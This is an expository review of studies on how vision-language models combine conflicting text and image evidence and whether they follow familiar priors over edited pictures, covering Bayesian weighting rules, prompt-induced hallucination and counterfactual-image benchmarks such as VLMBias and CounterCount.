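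They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it over many. With H(text) for the entropy when the model has only the text, and H(image) for the entropy when it has only the image, they defined:

relative uncertainty = 2 × [H(text) − H(image)] / [H(text) + H(image)]

If the entropy is 0.2 with the text and 0.6 with the image, the relative uncertainty is 2 × (−0.4) / 0.8 = −1. The negative value means the model is more certain of the text than of the image. In all six models tested, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as the relative uncertainty rose.

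The models differed in their balance point, the relative uncertainty at which they followed the text half the time. It was near or above zero for the LLaVA models. For the Qwen models it was below zero, so they followed the text half the time only when it was clearly easier than the picture. A simple count of choices can hide this difference. Qwen2-VL gave more image answers than Qwen2.5-VL, mainly because more of the pictures were easy for it, but Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images as measured by the balance point.

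Many studies try to compare the two sources fairly by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly from either one alone. This isn't enough, because a model answers correctly whether it favours the right answer by 2 to 1 or by 1,000 to 1, and only the larger lead is likely to survive a text that points firmly the other way. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) show the effect in *Beyond Modality Preference*, where they blurred pictures in three steps and tested Qwen3-VL with the picture alone and with a contradictory text. From the sharp pictures to the most blurred, accuracy with the picture alone fell from 85% to 65%, while the share of answers that matched the picture when the text contradicted it fell from 47% to 3%.

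Given these results, a model could still be relying entirely on whichever source it is more confident in, or adding together the evidence from both. It could also be following the text because the text is more convincing, or because the model gives text more weight than an equally convincing image.

### A rule for adding up the evidence

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) separated these possibilities with a method from the psychology of perception. They collected 2,765 questions, each paired with an image and a passage that supported different answers. In one, the image showed an invoice numbered 100001, while the passage gave the number as 52479. The questions came from three datasets, which covered scanned documents (DocVQA), ordinary photographs (VQAv2) and real-world scenes such as streets (RealworldQA).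 The passages for the first two datasets came from Deng and colleagues' study.

They blurred each image at six levels, from none to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the words in each passage with random ones. Combining these levels gave 36 conditions for each question. They tested four small open models under every condition: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

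The researchers recorded how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other. Call the answer that the text supports T and the answer that the image supports V. The preference with both sources present is:

joint log-odds = ln [P(T | text, image, question) / P(V | text, image, question)]

A positive value means the model favours the text's answer, and a negative value means it favours the image's. The values are natural logarithms of the odds, so 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 and 4 means odds of 55 to 1.

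By Bayes' rule, the joint log-odds are the sum of an evidence term and a prior term:

joint log-odds = ln [P(text, image | T) / P(text, image | V)] + ln [P(T | question) / P(V | question)]

The prior term is easy to measure. The tester asks the question with neither source and compares the probabilities of the two answers.

The evidence term covers both sources at once. To split it, Barua and colleagues assumed that the model treats the text and the image as independent once the answer is fixed, as two witnesses would be if they hadn't spoken to each other. Probabilities of independent things multiply, so their logarithms add:

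joint log-odds = text evidence + image evidence + prior

Nobody can directly observe how probable a model considers a passage if the answer is T. But when the model gets the passage and no image, the same reasoning gives log-odds equal to the text evidence plus the prior. One run with the text alone and one with the question alone are therefore enough, and the image works the same way:

text evidence = log-odds with text only − prior

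image evidence = log-odds with image only − prior

Subtracting the prior keeps it from being counted twice. Suppose the model's log-odds are +1 with the question alone, +5 with the question and text, and −1 with the question and image. Adding the last two gives 4, but both include the prior of +1. The text evidence is 5 − 1 = 4 and the image evidence is −1 − 1 = −2, so the joint log-odds should be 4 − 2 + 1 = 3.

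So far the rule describes an observer who gives each source the same force in combination as it has alone. Barua and colleagues allowed models to depart from this by adding two weights:

joint log-odds = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

The rule separates evidence strength from integration weight, which a preference ratio mixes together. Evidence strength is how far a source, taken alone, moves the log-odds away from the prior. Integration weight is how heavily the model counts that evidence when both sources are present, and an unbiased observer gives both sources a weight of 1. In the Berkeley experiment with the raised bar, the weights expressed how reliable sight and touch were, whereas under this rule blurring the image weakens its evidence without changing its weight.

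### How well the rule predicts

The researchers fitted the two weights separately for each model and dataset, using only conditions in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted the joint log-odds for new questions in the 25 conditions in which both sources were degraded. R² is the share of the variation in the log-odds that a rule accounts for, with 1 for perfect prediction. These are averages over the three datasets:

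| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus an interaction between sources | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The rule that a model follows the more confident source does worst in every column, which is good evidence that these models combine the sources. Fitting the weights helps a lot, so the models favour one source or at least discount the evidence they get. Adding an interaction term, which lets the text's influence depend on how convincing the image is, barely improves the fit. This is surprising, because the layers of a language model mix image and text tokens freely. Even a random forest, a statistical method that can pick up complicated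 patterns, raised R² by at most 0.015 when the researchers fitted both methods to the whole grid.

As a harder test, Barua and colleagues applied the same weights to other kinds of damage. They blacked out pixels instead of blurring them, and rewrote the passages to stay fluent but support the answer less and less. One passage first gave a skier's brand as Rossignol but ended up describing only a fast run down an icy slope. The old weights gave an R² within 0.021 of what new weights achieved, so they probably reflect more than how models react to blur and scrambled words.

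The rule fits Gemma 3 less closely, with an R² of 0.69 that leaves nearly a third of the variation unexplained. For three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, R² ranged from 0.76 to 0.87.

### How a text can win with the smaller weight

Suppose a model has no preference between two answers before it gets any evidence, so the prior is 0. The text alone gives log-odds of 4, and the image alone gives −2. In combination, the model counts the text at 0.6 of its strength and the image in full:

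0 + (0.6 × 4) + (1.0 × −2) = 2.4 − 2 = 0.4

The text's answer is favored by about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%, even though the model gives the image more weight. If garbling a few words lowers the text evidence to 3, the sum becomes 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, and the image's answer is favored with a probability of 55%. Anyone who recorded only the model's choices would report a preference for text in the first case and for vision in the second, although the model's weights were the same in both.

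Qwen3.5-4B behaved much like this. Inserting its average figures for undamaged images and passages into the rule gives:

| Dataset | Text weight × evidence | Image weight × evidence | Prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.542 × 4.357 = 2.36 | 0.820 × −3.029 = −2.48 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Photographs | 0.426 × 6.130 = 2.61 | 0.756 × −3.012 = −2.28 | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| Real-world scenes | 0.477 × 4.768 = 2.27 | 0.707 × −1.653 = −1.17 | −0.10 | 1.00 |

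The image has the larger weight in every row. On the documents, the image and the text almost cancel out. On the real-world scenes, the text's answer leads by 2.7 to 1, mostly because the image evidence is much weaker there.

Across all four models and three datasets, the average evidence from an undamaged text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from the image. Barua and colleagues use this difference to explain "blind faith in text". A passage that states the answer is very convincing, while a picture needs interpreting, so a model can follow text most of the time without being biased towards it. Gemma 3 followed text more than Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, but its text weight was only 0.96 to 1.27 times its image weight. For Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V, the text weight was 0.56 to 0.68 times the image weight.

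The same arithmetic could also explain the other reports. A long formula is weaker evidence than a short one if the model struggles to work with it, which would explain why models turned to the plots as the polynomials got harder. A model with a large image weight or very good vision would favour pictures. But these are explanations after the fact. Barua and colleagues did not measure evidence strength in the omni-modal models or on the polynomials, so a real difference in weights could explain either result.

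### Limits of the measurement

The evidence ratio depends on how the experimenters prepared the pictures. They shrank every image to about 276,000 pixels to make the three datasets comparable. The scanned documents originally had about fifteen times as many pixels, and shrinking obscures small print more than it obscures the colour of the sky. Even with "clean" images, models that had only the image preferred its intended answer in 69 to 91% of cases, compared with 92 to 96% for the text. Some of the text's advantage therefore comes from the models' difficulty in reading images rather than from a preference for text.

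The estimated weights for text and image are less certain than the predictions. When the researchers fitted average log-odds for each condition instead of individual questions, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V still gave the image more weight. But Qwen2.5-VL's ratio of text weight to image weight on the real-world scenes fell from 1.44 to 1.09, and Gemma 3's fell from 1.27 to 0.95. Small biases measured in these two models may therefore come from the fitting method.

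The order of the sources also complicates these results, because Barua and colleagues always put the image before the text. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped the two without moving the instructions. Putting the image after a contradictory description raised the share of answers that matched the image by 12 to 28 percentage points in three vision-language models. One was Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had the largest relative text weight in Barua and colleagues' results, so part of that weight may reflect the text's position.

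Deng and colleagues had reported the opposite effect of order. In their layout, the instructions and the warning moved along with the text. Li and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and putting the image last lowered the share of image answers by 29 points. Putting the image last raised the share by 10 points when the instructions and the warning were fixed at the start, so a preference measured in a single layout depends partly on that layout.

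Barua and colleagues also had their models choose between two supplied answers. They scored each answer by its average log-probability per token, which only approximates the true log-odds for longer answers. A model may also be very unlikely to give either answer. Gemma 3 at first gave the two candidates a combined probability of around 3 in 100 million in a typical case, partly because it tended to begin with a capital letter. The researchers had to start its reply with "The answer is" to get a meaningful comparison. When they let the models reason first and then pick a lettered option, 75 to 82% of the consistent choices agreed with the log-odds, rising to 82 to 94% where the preference was strongest.

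Commercial models usually don't reveal the probabilities that the rule needs, but their answers give some evidence that they also shift between sources when one gets harder to read. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) paired 229 charts with written reports that gave different figures, then degraded either the chart or the report. GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash moved away from a degraded chart more than from a degraded report, as did all six small open models. On arithmetic problems, where the picture was just a typed problem, five of the six open models did the reverse. Ghosh and colleagues tried to allow for unequal damage by comparing accuracy with each source alone. But Pan and colleagues' blurred pictures show that accuracy can hide most of the loss of evidence, so the reversal may come from evidence strength, from the weights, or from both.

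### When the request contains the false claim

In ordinary use, the contradiction may be part of the user's request. A user who asks for a description of "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three gives the model a wrong number, even though they aren't offering evidence or asking for a count.

In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) tested how three open models of about seven billion parameters respond to prompts that overstate the number of objects in a picture. They first asked each model to count the objects and kept only the pictures it counted correctly. Then they asked it to describe one to five more objects than there were. For pictures with two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but adopted the false one in about 20 to 40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. For pictures with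 more than four objects, they adopted the false number in up to 80 to 90% of cases, almost regardless of how far off it was. In one example, a model described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

The models had counted all these pictures correctly, but with less confidence as the number of objects grew. Above four objects, the probability of the right count fell and that of neighbouring numbers rose. This fits the idea that models are more likely to follow a claim in the text when the image evidence is weaker. But confidence is only part of the explanation, since its correlation with the models' behaviour on individual pictures was 0.37 and 0.46 in two models and 0.1 in LLaVA-OneVision.

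Rudman and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that carry the false number into the answer. They focused on attention heads, small components that move information from one token's position to another. They disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with an average, and identified the three to ten in each model that mattered most. Disabling these reduced the share of answers with the false number from 43, 57 and 64% in the three models to 1, 3 and 10%, and the share with the true number rose to between 71 and 78%. The models still counted about as well as before, or slightly better, when asked a neutral question. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect.

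Disabling the same heads also made the models less likely to repeat a false colour from the prompt. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision process images differently but share a language model, and five of their ten most important heads were the same, so the copying seems to happen largely in the language model. It can only happen when the prompt contains a number or colour to copy.

### A supplied text is a different rival from a stored expectation

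A model may say that a five-legged dog has four legs even when "four" appears nowhere in the prompt. The user then has no wrong caption to delete, and disabling the attention heads that copy from the prompt may not correct the answer. A model that answers correctly despite false captions may still favor its own language priors over the picture.

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested whether models respond differently to the same passage when it is shown as a picture instead of text. They asked each of 13 models every factual question five times without any evidence and kept the questions that the model always answered the same way. They then gave the model a passage that contradicted this stored answer, either as ordinary text or as a picture of that text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently adopted the passage's answer 2.5 times as often from the picture as from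 the text on one dataset, and 1.6 times as often on the other. The LLaVA models gave up their stored answers more readily for ordinary text.

The researchers also gave each model a text and a picture of another text. The two contradicted each other and the answer the model had learned. Reversing their order changed which one the model followed more often in 8 of the 13 models on one dataset and 6 on the other. These results show that how much a model relies on what it has learned depends on the form of the contradicting information. They don't show how models would treat a photograph, because the pictures contained only writing.

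In Barua and colleagues' rule, the stored expectation is the prior, but their experiment tested its role only weakly. The questions concerned things like invoice numbers and the colour of a traffic light, for which neither answer was much more likely in advance. The average prior for each model and dataset was within 0.7 of zero. By comparison, the prior for the invented dog in the first section was 5.27, because "four" was 194 times as likely as "five" without the picture. The researchers varied the text and the image in many ways but never varied the prior separately. When they estimated the prior's weight from the data, it was close to the expected 1 in three models but only 0.53 to 0.66 in Qwen3.5.

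The rule also can't show whether the model discounted the picture of the dog, because that case has no passage. With the picture, "four" still leads by 1.7 to 1, or 0.54 in log-odds. The image evidence is defined as the change from the prior of 5.27, which is 5.27 − 0.54 = 4.73 in favour of five. Adding it back to the prior reproduces the model's answer, but it would do so for any answer. The picture may have supplied 4.73 and the model used all of it, or the picture may have supplied much more and the model discounted it in favour of its prior about dogs. To tell these apart, a tester has to change the prior, or compare pictures that contradict it with pictures that don't.

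## What do models answer when a picture breaks a familiar pattern?

A counterfactual image is edited or generated so that the right answer to a question about it differs from the expected one. For example, it might show a dog with five legs or an Adidas shoe with four stripes. Testers can ask about the image without putting a false claim in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues describe WHOOPS! (2023) as a test of visual common sense that used synthetic images that defied it. HallusionBench (2024) asked yes-or-no questions about hand-edited pictures and visual illusions. ViLP (2025) used pictures from image generators and put misleading text in the prompt. The main results here come from three later tests: VLMBias, by Vo and colleagues, which includes the five-legged animals from the first section; *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026); and PriVE-Bench, by Sun and colleagues.

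### How to build the test

The tester starts with a subject that has a well-known usual answer. For the animals in VLMBias, Vo and colleagues had a language model list 100 familiar animals, whose usual number of legs nobody disputes. Choosing such subjects fixes the prior answer before any model is tested, so the tester can't invent an expectation afterwards to explain each wrong answer.

An image generator then draws the subject and changes one feature, such as by adding a leg to a dog. The background, the lighting and the rest of the dog should stay the same, so they can't explain a change in the answer.

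People have to check generated pictures because image generators also tend to draw the familiar pattern. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings on its badge, it often drew the usual four. If nobody caught the error, a model that correctly answered "four" would be marked wrong. After discarding failed and unclear pictures, they had 91 animals left: 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five.

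The model also has to answer questions about unedited pictures. This catches models that don't recognise the subject, don't know how many legs it usually has or misunderstand the question. It doesn't catch models that can't count legs, so the tester has to look at which wrong answers a model gives.

The question should be neutral, like Vo and colleagues' counting questions. In CounterCount's main version, the model also gets four options in random order: the true number, the usual number and two others. For a parrot with four legs, the options are two, three, four and five. Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions because models tend to answer "yes".

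Finally, the tester sorts the responses into grounded answers, prior answers and others. This keeps ordinary miscounts from inflating the prior-following rate, which is the share of responses that give the prior answer. All three shares matter because a model can have a low prior-following rate just by making more mistakes of other kinds. On VLMBias, xAI's Grok-4 gave the prior answer 54% of the time, compared with 74% for OpenAI's o4-mini, but Grok-4 was right slightly less often (18% against 20%).

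### Extra legs, stripes and rows

Vo and colleagues tested five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They used the default settings, and three of the models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini) were reasoning models. All five answered every question about 66 unedited pictures correctly. On the main test, their average accuracy was 17.05% and their average prior-following rate was 75.70%. The averages cover seven kinds of picture:

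| Domain | What the researchers changed | Accuracy | Prior-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added one leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | Changed the stripes, rings or points of shoe and car logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | Added or removed one star or stripe | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) pieces | Removed or replaced one piece | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | Added or removed one row or column | 2.3% | 93.5% |
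| Optical illusions | Altered half of them so that the usual answer became wrong | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | Made one cell break the pattern around it | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The last two rows, illusions and patterned grids, make the overall averages hard to interpret. Half of the illusions are the original versions, for which the usual answer is right. The models got 78% of these right but only 24% of the altered ones. In the patterned grids, the expectation comes from the neighbouring cells rather than from training. Averaging only the other five domains gives an accuracy of 9% and a prior-following rate of 87%, so the overall averages understate how often these models gave the usual answer about familiar subjects.

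The models also repeated their mistakes. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times on the whole test. On average, a model gave its most common answer to a question in 93% of runs and never gave the right answer to 73% of the questions. Random misreading would have produced more varied answers. When asked how confident they were, the two models gave an average of 91%.

Some differences in accuracy between pictures do suggest weak vision. Accuracy was 17.6% for shoe logos but 0.4% for car logos, which usually take up much less of the picture. Birds' legs were slightly harder to count than mammals' thicker legs, and stripes packed side by side were harder to count than separate stars.

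Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which reached an accuracy of 30.7% with a prior-following rate of 57.4%. It got 84.7% of the questions about chess pieces right but only 4.8% of those about animals, so its higher average doesn't mean it had stopped answering from expectation. The extra legs were detectable, since Moondream-2B, a very small model that counts by marking each item's position, answered 74% of the animal questions correctly.

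People do much better on the animals, even after a brief look. Vo and colleagues asked 78 people ten questions each, half of them about edited pictures, and showed each picture for a limited time. After 0.2 seconds, people answered correctly for 50% of the edited pictures and gave the usual number for 34%. Accuracy rose to 70% at half a second, 83% at one second and 94% at two seconds, when only 5% of answers gave the usual number. The paper's conclusion reports human accuracy of about 45% to 96% on the whole benchmark, but the study with people covered only animals.

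People may have an advantage in this comparison because someone who has already seen two or three animals with extra legs may start looking for more, which a model that gets one question at a time can't do. But that is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 94% to 2%.

### Smaller counts and newer models

A modified US flag in VLMBias has 14 stripes, and a chessboard with one piece missing has 31 pieces. Models may get such pictures wrong because they count poorly, so Alzahrani and colleagues kept most counts small. Their 554 pairs, each with an ordinary picture and an edited one, cover 379 subjects in 17 categories. The edited pictures include a rabbit with four ears, a car with six wheels and a giraffe with five heads. The researchers generated both versions with the same program, Google's Nano Banana, and checked every pair by hand.

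The test covered 14 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, plus GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, all 16 with reasoning switched off. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones. The models gave the usual number in 39.1% of their responses to edited pictures and some other wrong number in 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of the errors.

This 77% is a share of errors, so it is not directly comparable with the 75.70% reported for VLMBias, which is a share of all responses. As a share of errors, the VLMBias figure is 75.70 / (100 − 17.05) = 91%.

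In CounterCount, the usual number was one of three wrong options, so it would have made up a third of the errors if the models had chosen among them at random. That benchmark is too low when the usual number is close to the true one, because miscounts also tend to be close to the true number. The pattern persisted without answer options. When the models had to complete a sentence instead, accuracy was 46.8% and the prior-following rate was 39.3%, so the usual number made up 74% of the errors.

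Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of accuracy on edited ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on edited ones. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, did better on the edited pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%.

The two studies found different effects of model size. On VLMBias, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the prior answer more often than the 7-billion version, 68% against 53%, and was less accurate. In CounterCount, larger open models were more accurate and followed the prior less in every family except Gemma 3. Larger models may have stronger priors but also better visual perception, in which case the net effect could differ from one generation to the next.

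Results also varied widely with the subject of the picture. Models answered correctly for 82% of the edited houses and other buildings and gave the usual number for 9%. For insects and other crawling creatures, they answered correctly for 20% and gave the usual number for 73%. The expectation should be firmer for insects, because an insect has six legs, while a cottage can have one chimney or three. Insect legs are also thinner and more numerous than chimneys, so weak vision could have contributed to the errors.

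Models overlooked removed parts far more often than added ones. They gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of the pictures with something removed, such as a cat with three legs, and for 22 to 36% of those with something added. The log-odds calculation suggests a reason. A second tail in plain view is very unlikely if the cat has only one, so it is strong evidence against the usual count. A leg that isn't visible may be behind another leg, so seeing only three is weaker evidence against four. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the edited area fully visible, but a model trained on ordinary photographs may still allow for hidden legs. The question can also mislead when nothing is left to count, since "How many red cheeks does this pikachu have?" suggests that there are some.

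People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones. These figures are based on majority votes among 25 people per picture, all of whom had first scored at least 87.5% on a trial that included six edited pictures. Majority voting hides individual mistakes. If each person were right only 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of 25 would still be right about 98% of the time. Given the trial, the people in this study were probably each right much more often than that, but the figures don't measure how often one unprepared person would be right. Vo and colleagues' study of individuals comes closer to measuring that.

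### Stating the usual fact first

PriVE-Bench has 1,469 edited pictures, which go beyond counting to include objects with an expected part missing, changed fashion logos, and common objects that break a convention. Sun and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, and two each from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families. They turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level. Their prompts state the usual fact before asking about the picture.

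Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| Domain | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, edited | Prior-following rate, edited | Other, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% | 3.9% |
| Counting | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% | 5.1% |
| Fashion | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 2.1% |
| Common objects | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% | 0.6% |
| Brain scans | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% | 6.2% |

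When the models were wrong about an edited picture, they usually gave the answer that fit the familiar pattern. But they also got about a third of the questions about unedited fashion pictures wrong. The scores for edited pictures include subjects that a model got wrong even in the unedited picture, which a stricter analysis would exclude for that model.

GPT-5 scored 85% on the edited common objects and 73% on the unedited ones. Its prompts had just stated what such objects normally look like, which may have warned it that something was wrong and even led it to doubt some ordinary pictures. If so, a leading prompt can sometimes push a model away from the prior answer. The data don't establish this, because Sun and colleagues' main results don't include the same questions in neutral wording.

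Language models also graded the yes-or-no and open-ended answers from written criteria, without access to the pictures. Sun and colleagues used one grader for the commercial models and another for the open ones, so comparisons between the two groups are somewhat less certain.

### The brain scans

An MRI scanner can record the same slice of a brain in several ways, called sequences, which make the same tissue look brighter or darker. Sun and colleagues took aligned images from two sequences and copied the tumour region from one into the other, so the tumour's contrast came from a different sequence than the surrounding brain's. The models had to judge whether the region was consistent with the rest of the image. The test used 250 of these edited scans, all made without an image generator.

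The label "prior-following" is doubtful here, because the models may not have been able to tell the edited scans from the ordinary ones at all. If a model can't tell them apart, its accuracies on the two sets should add up to about 100%, whether it always calls the region consistent (100% on ordinary scans, 0% on edited ones), always calls it inconsistent (the reverse), or guesses at random (about 50% on each). A model that can tell them apart should have a higher total, but all eight models had totals below 100%.

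Gemma-3-12B, for example, scored 31.1% on ordinary scans and 66.8% on edited ones, which add up to 97.9. InternVL3.5-8B scored 72.4% and 19.9%, which add up to 92.3. Together, the scores suggest that the two models lean towards opposite answers and that neither can tell edited scans from ordinary ones. In signal detection terms, the models have different criteria, and both have a sensitivity close to zero. The scores on edited scans alone would make Gemma seem much better than InternVL at resisting its expectations.

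The comparison with guessing is rough because some questions were multiple-choice or open-ended, which are harder to guess correctly. But the low scores on ordinary scans are enough reason not to attribute the 59% of prior answers to a learned expectation. Sun and colleagues recommend treating these results as a stress test and point out that the task isn't a diagnosis.

### Why the headline figures differ

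The averages of the three tests range from 17% to 50% accuracy on edited pictures:

| | VLMBias | CounterCount | PriVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 5, from 2025 | 16, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | 8, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Question | Neutral | Neutral, with four options | States the usual fact |
| Reasoning | Default settings | Off | Off or minimal |
| Accuracy, unedited | 100% | 91.6% | 74.5% |
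| Accuracy, edited | 17.1% | 49.5% | 37.6% |
| Prior-following rate | 75.7% | 39.1% | 58.8% |

GPT-5 scored 30.7% on VLMBias and 46.7% on PriVE-Bench. Because a single model's score can differ by 16 points between tests, the table's increase from 17% to 50% shouldn't be read as progress. GPT-5's reasoning settings also differed, but using less reasoning on PriVE-Bench is unlikely to have raised its score. The choice of pictures probably matters more. GPT-5 answered only 15.1% of PriVE-Bench's counting questions correctly, and the easier domains raised its average.

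Leading wording can't be the main reason for the differences either. Models scored higher on PriVE-Bench, where the questions include the usual fact, than on VLMBias, where they don't. The wording may still lower scores on PriVE-Bench, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the pictures and models.

The size of the count has a clearer effect. In CounterCount, accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when there were two things to count to 20% when there were seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall in this way, presumably because recalling a large number is no harder than recalling a small one. Some VLMBias pictures require much longer counts. A standard Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and none of the five models was ever right about a board with a line added or removed. A model that can't reliably count that many lines has good reason to answer 19,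 so these errors are weak evidence of whether it gives its expectation too much weight.

Larger edits are also easier to see. VLMBias's edits to animals and game boards change the usual count by only one, while CounterCount includes a giraffe with four extra heads.

The effect of image quality is harder to assess. Vo and colleagues showed each picture in three sizes, and average accuracy rose only from 15.4% at 384 pixels to 18.3% at 1,152. They concluded that a lack of detail didn't cause the errors. But o4-mini gained 5.9 points while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost nothing, and detail can determine the answer for some pictures even when the average changes little. A finer view of the five-legged wolf changed Qwen3.8-27B's answer from four to five in every run.

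None of the three studies covers the GPT-6 series, the Claude Fable 5 series, or Gemini 3.5 and 4, so their figures aren't current scores for the strongest models. In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) gave the model four drawings in the style of VLMBias, including a cat with six legs and a US-style flag with seven stripes. The model answered correctly on all four. This is weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because the drawings were crude, with the cat's legs evenly spaced in a row, and the words "Count carefully!" appeared below the cat.

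### Objections to edited pictures

Image generators and vision-language models learn from similar material, so they may be biased toward the same familiar patterns. A picture enters a test only if the generator produced it successfully and people accepted it. If generators fail most often at breaking the strongest patterns, as with the Audi badge, the tests will contain too few of the hardest cases and overstate the models' accuracy.

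Models could also do better or worse on images from their own company's generator. Vo and colleagues found little sign of this. On the animal images, which Gemini 2.0 Flash edited, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 both gave the prior answer every time. On the logo images, which the paper attributes to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 gave the prior answer 89% of the time, compared with 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

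The agreement between models doesn't rule out image artefacts that affect all of them. An added leg may be blurred or join the body at an odd angle, so a model might mistake it for a shadow. In CounterCount, only the edited picture in each pair went through the extra editing step, so damage to the image could explain some of the 42-point drop. A useful control would be to edit a picture in the same way without changing the answer, as Agarwal and colleagues did when they erased irrelevant objects.

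The flags, chess pieces and game boards in VLMBias are better evidence against this explanation. Vo and colleagues drew them with code, so they contain no generator artefacts, and the models still gave the prior answer in 68 to 93% of cases. Because many of these pictures involve large counts, they don't show how much artefacts matter for the animals. The best evidence that the animals' extra legs are clear enough is that people and Moondream-2B could usually count them.

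Published tests can also end up in training data. Batra's script downloads the VLMBias pictures and the right answers from a public website, and a developer collecting training data could do the same. A newer model might score well because it has memorised the answers. It could also learn a shortcut, since adding one to the usual number of legs gives the right answer for every edited animal in VLMBias. This shortcut would fail on unedited animals and on CounterCount, where the edits raise or lower the count by varying amounts. A high score is more convincing if the pictures are new and the model also gets the unedited versions right.

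Leakage can also lower scores. Sun and colleagues took many of their original photographs from the web, and a model that has memorized one might answer based on the version in its training data. Either way, scores become harder to interpret the longer a test has been public.

Perhaps the most common objection to these tests is that people rarely see five-legged dogs. The tests measure only how a model responds to unusual pictures, and they don't predict how often it will be wrong in everyday use.

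But some of the edits are realistic, since dogs do lose legs, people lose fingers and cars lose wheels. Missing parts like these are far more common in real life than extra heads or tails, and the models in CounterCount also overlooked them most often.

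## Did the model fail to see, or see and not use it?

When a model answers that a five-legged dog has four legs, its vision may have been too weak to detect the fifth, or information about the fifth leg may have reached the language model, which gave the usual number anyway. A developer would address the first problem with a better encoder or a more detailed view of the image, and the second by changing how the model weighs the information it already has.

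If the model can't see the fifth leg, its internal activity shouldn't differ between five-legged and four-legged dogs, and changing only the text around the picture shouldn't help. The model should also struggle to count similar details on objects it has no expectations about. If it sees the leg but doesn't use it, its internal activity should differ between the two dogs, and weakening its expectation of four legs should produce the right answer without any change to the picture.

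Many errors probably fall between not seeing the evidence and seeing it but not using it. As in the earlier log-odds example of the blurred photograph, a perceiver can take some evidence of a fifth leg into account and still have good reason to answer "four". So evidence that a model saw the leg isn't enough to show that it weighed the picture wrongly.

### Ruling out other causes first

An early attempt to isolate the language prior came from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, who tested simpler abilities first. One of their generated pictures shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword instead of a torch. For each such picture, a model takes four tests and judges one true and one false statement in each:

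| Test | What the model gets | Statements to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An ordinary picture and an instruction to use common sense | The statue holds a torch; the statue holds a sword |
| Perception | The unusual picture | The statue is there; an umbrella is there |
| Willingness to contradict common sense | The unusual picture and a sentence saying that the statue holds a sword | The statue holds a sword; the statue holds a torch |
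| Language prior | The unusual picture alone | The statue holds a sword; the statue holds a torch |

A model has to judge both statements correctly to pass a test, so random guessing passes a quarter of the time. The final score covers only cases where the model passed the other three tests.

The third test identifies models that won't call an unusual statement true even when the prompt has just stated it as fact. LLaVA-1.5 13B passed in only 41% of the cases where it had the relevant knowledge. Weak vision can't easily explain those failures, because the prompt gives the unusual fact in words.

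Testing in stages changed how some models compared. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B passed the language prior test in 20.9% and 21.0% of all cases. When Lee and colleagues counted only the cases in which a model had passed the earlier tests, the scores were 42.0% and 14.6%. LLaVA had evidently failed many of the cases for reasons other than language priors. The score of the best model, GPT-4o, hardly changed (89.4% and 89.8%).

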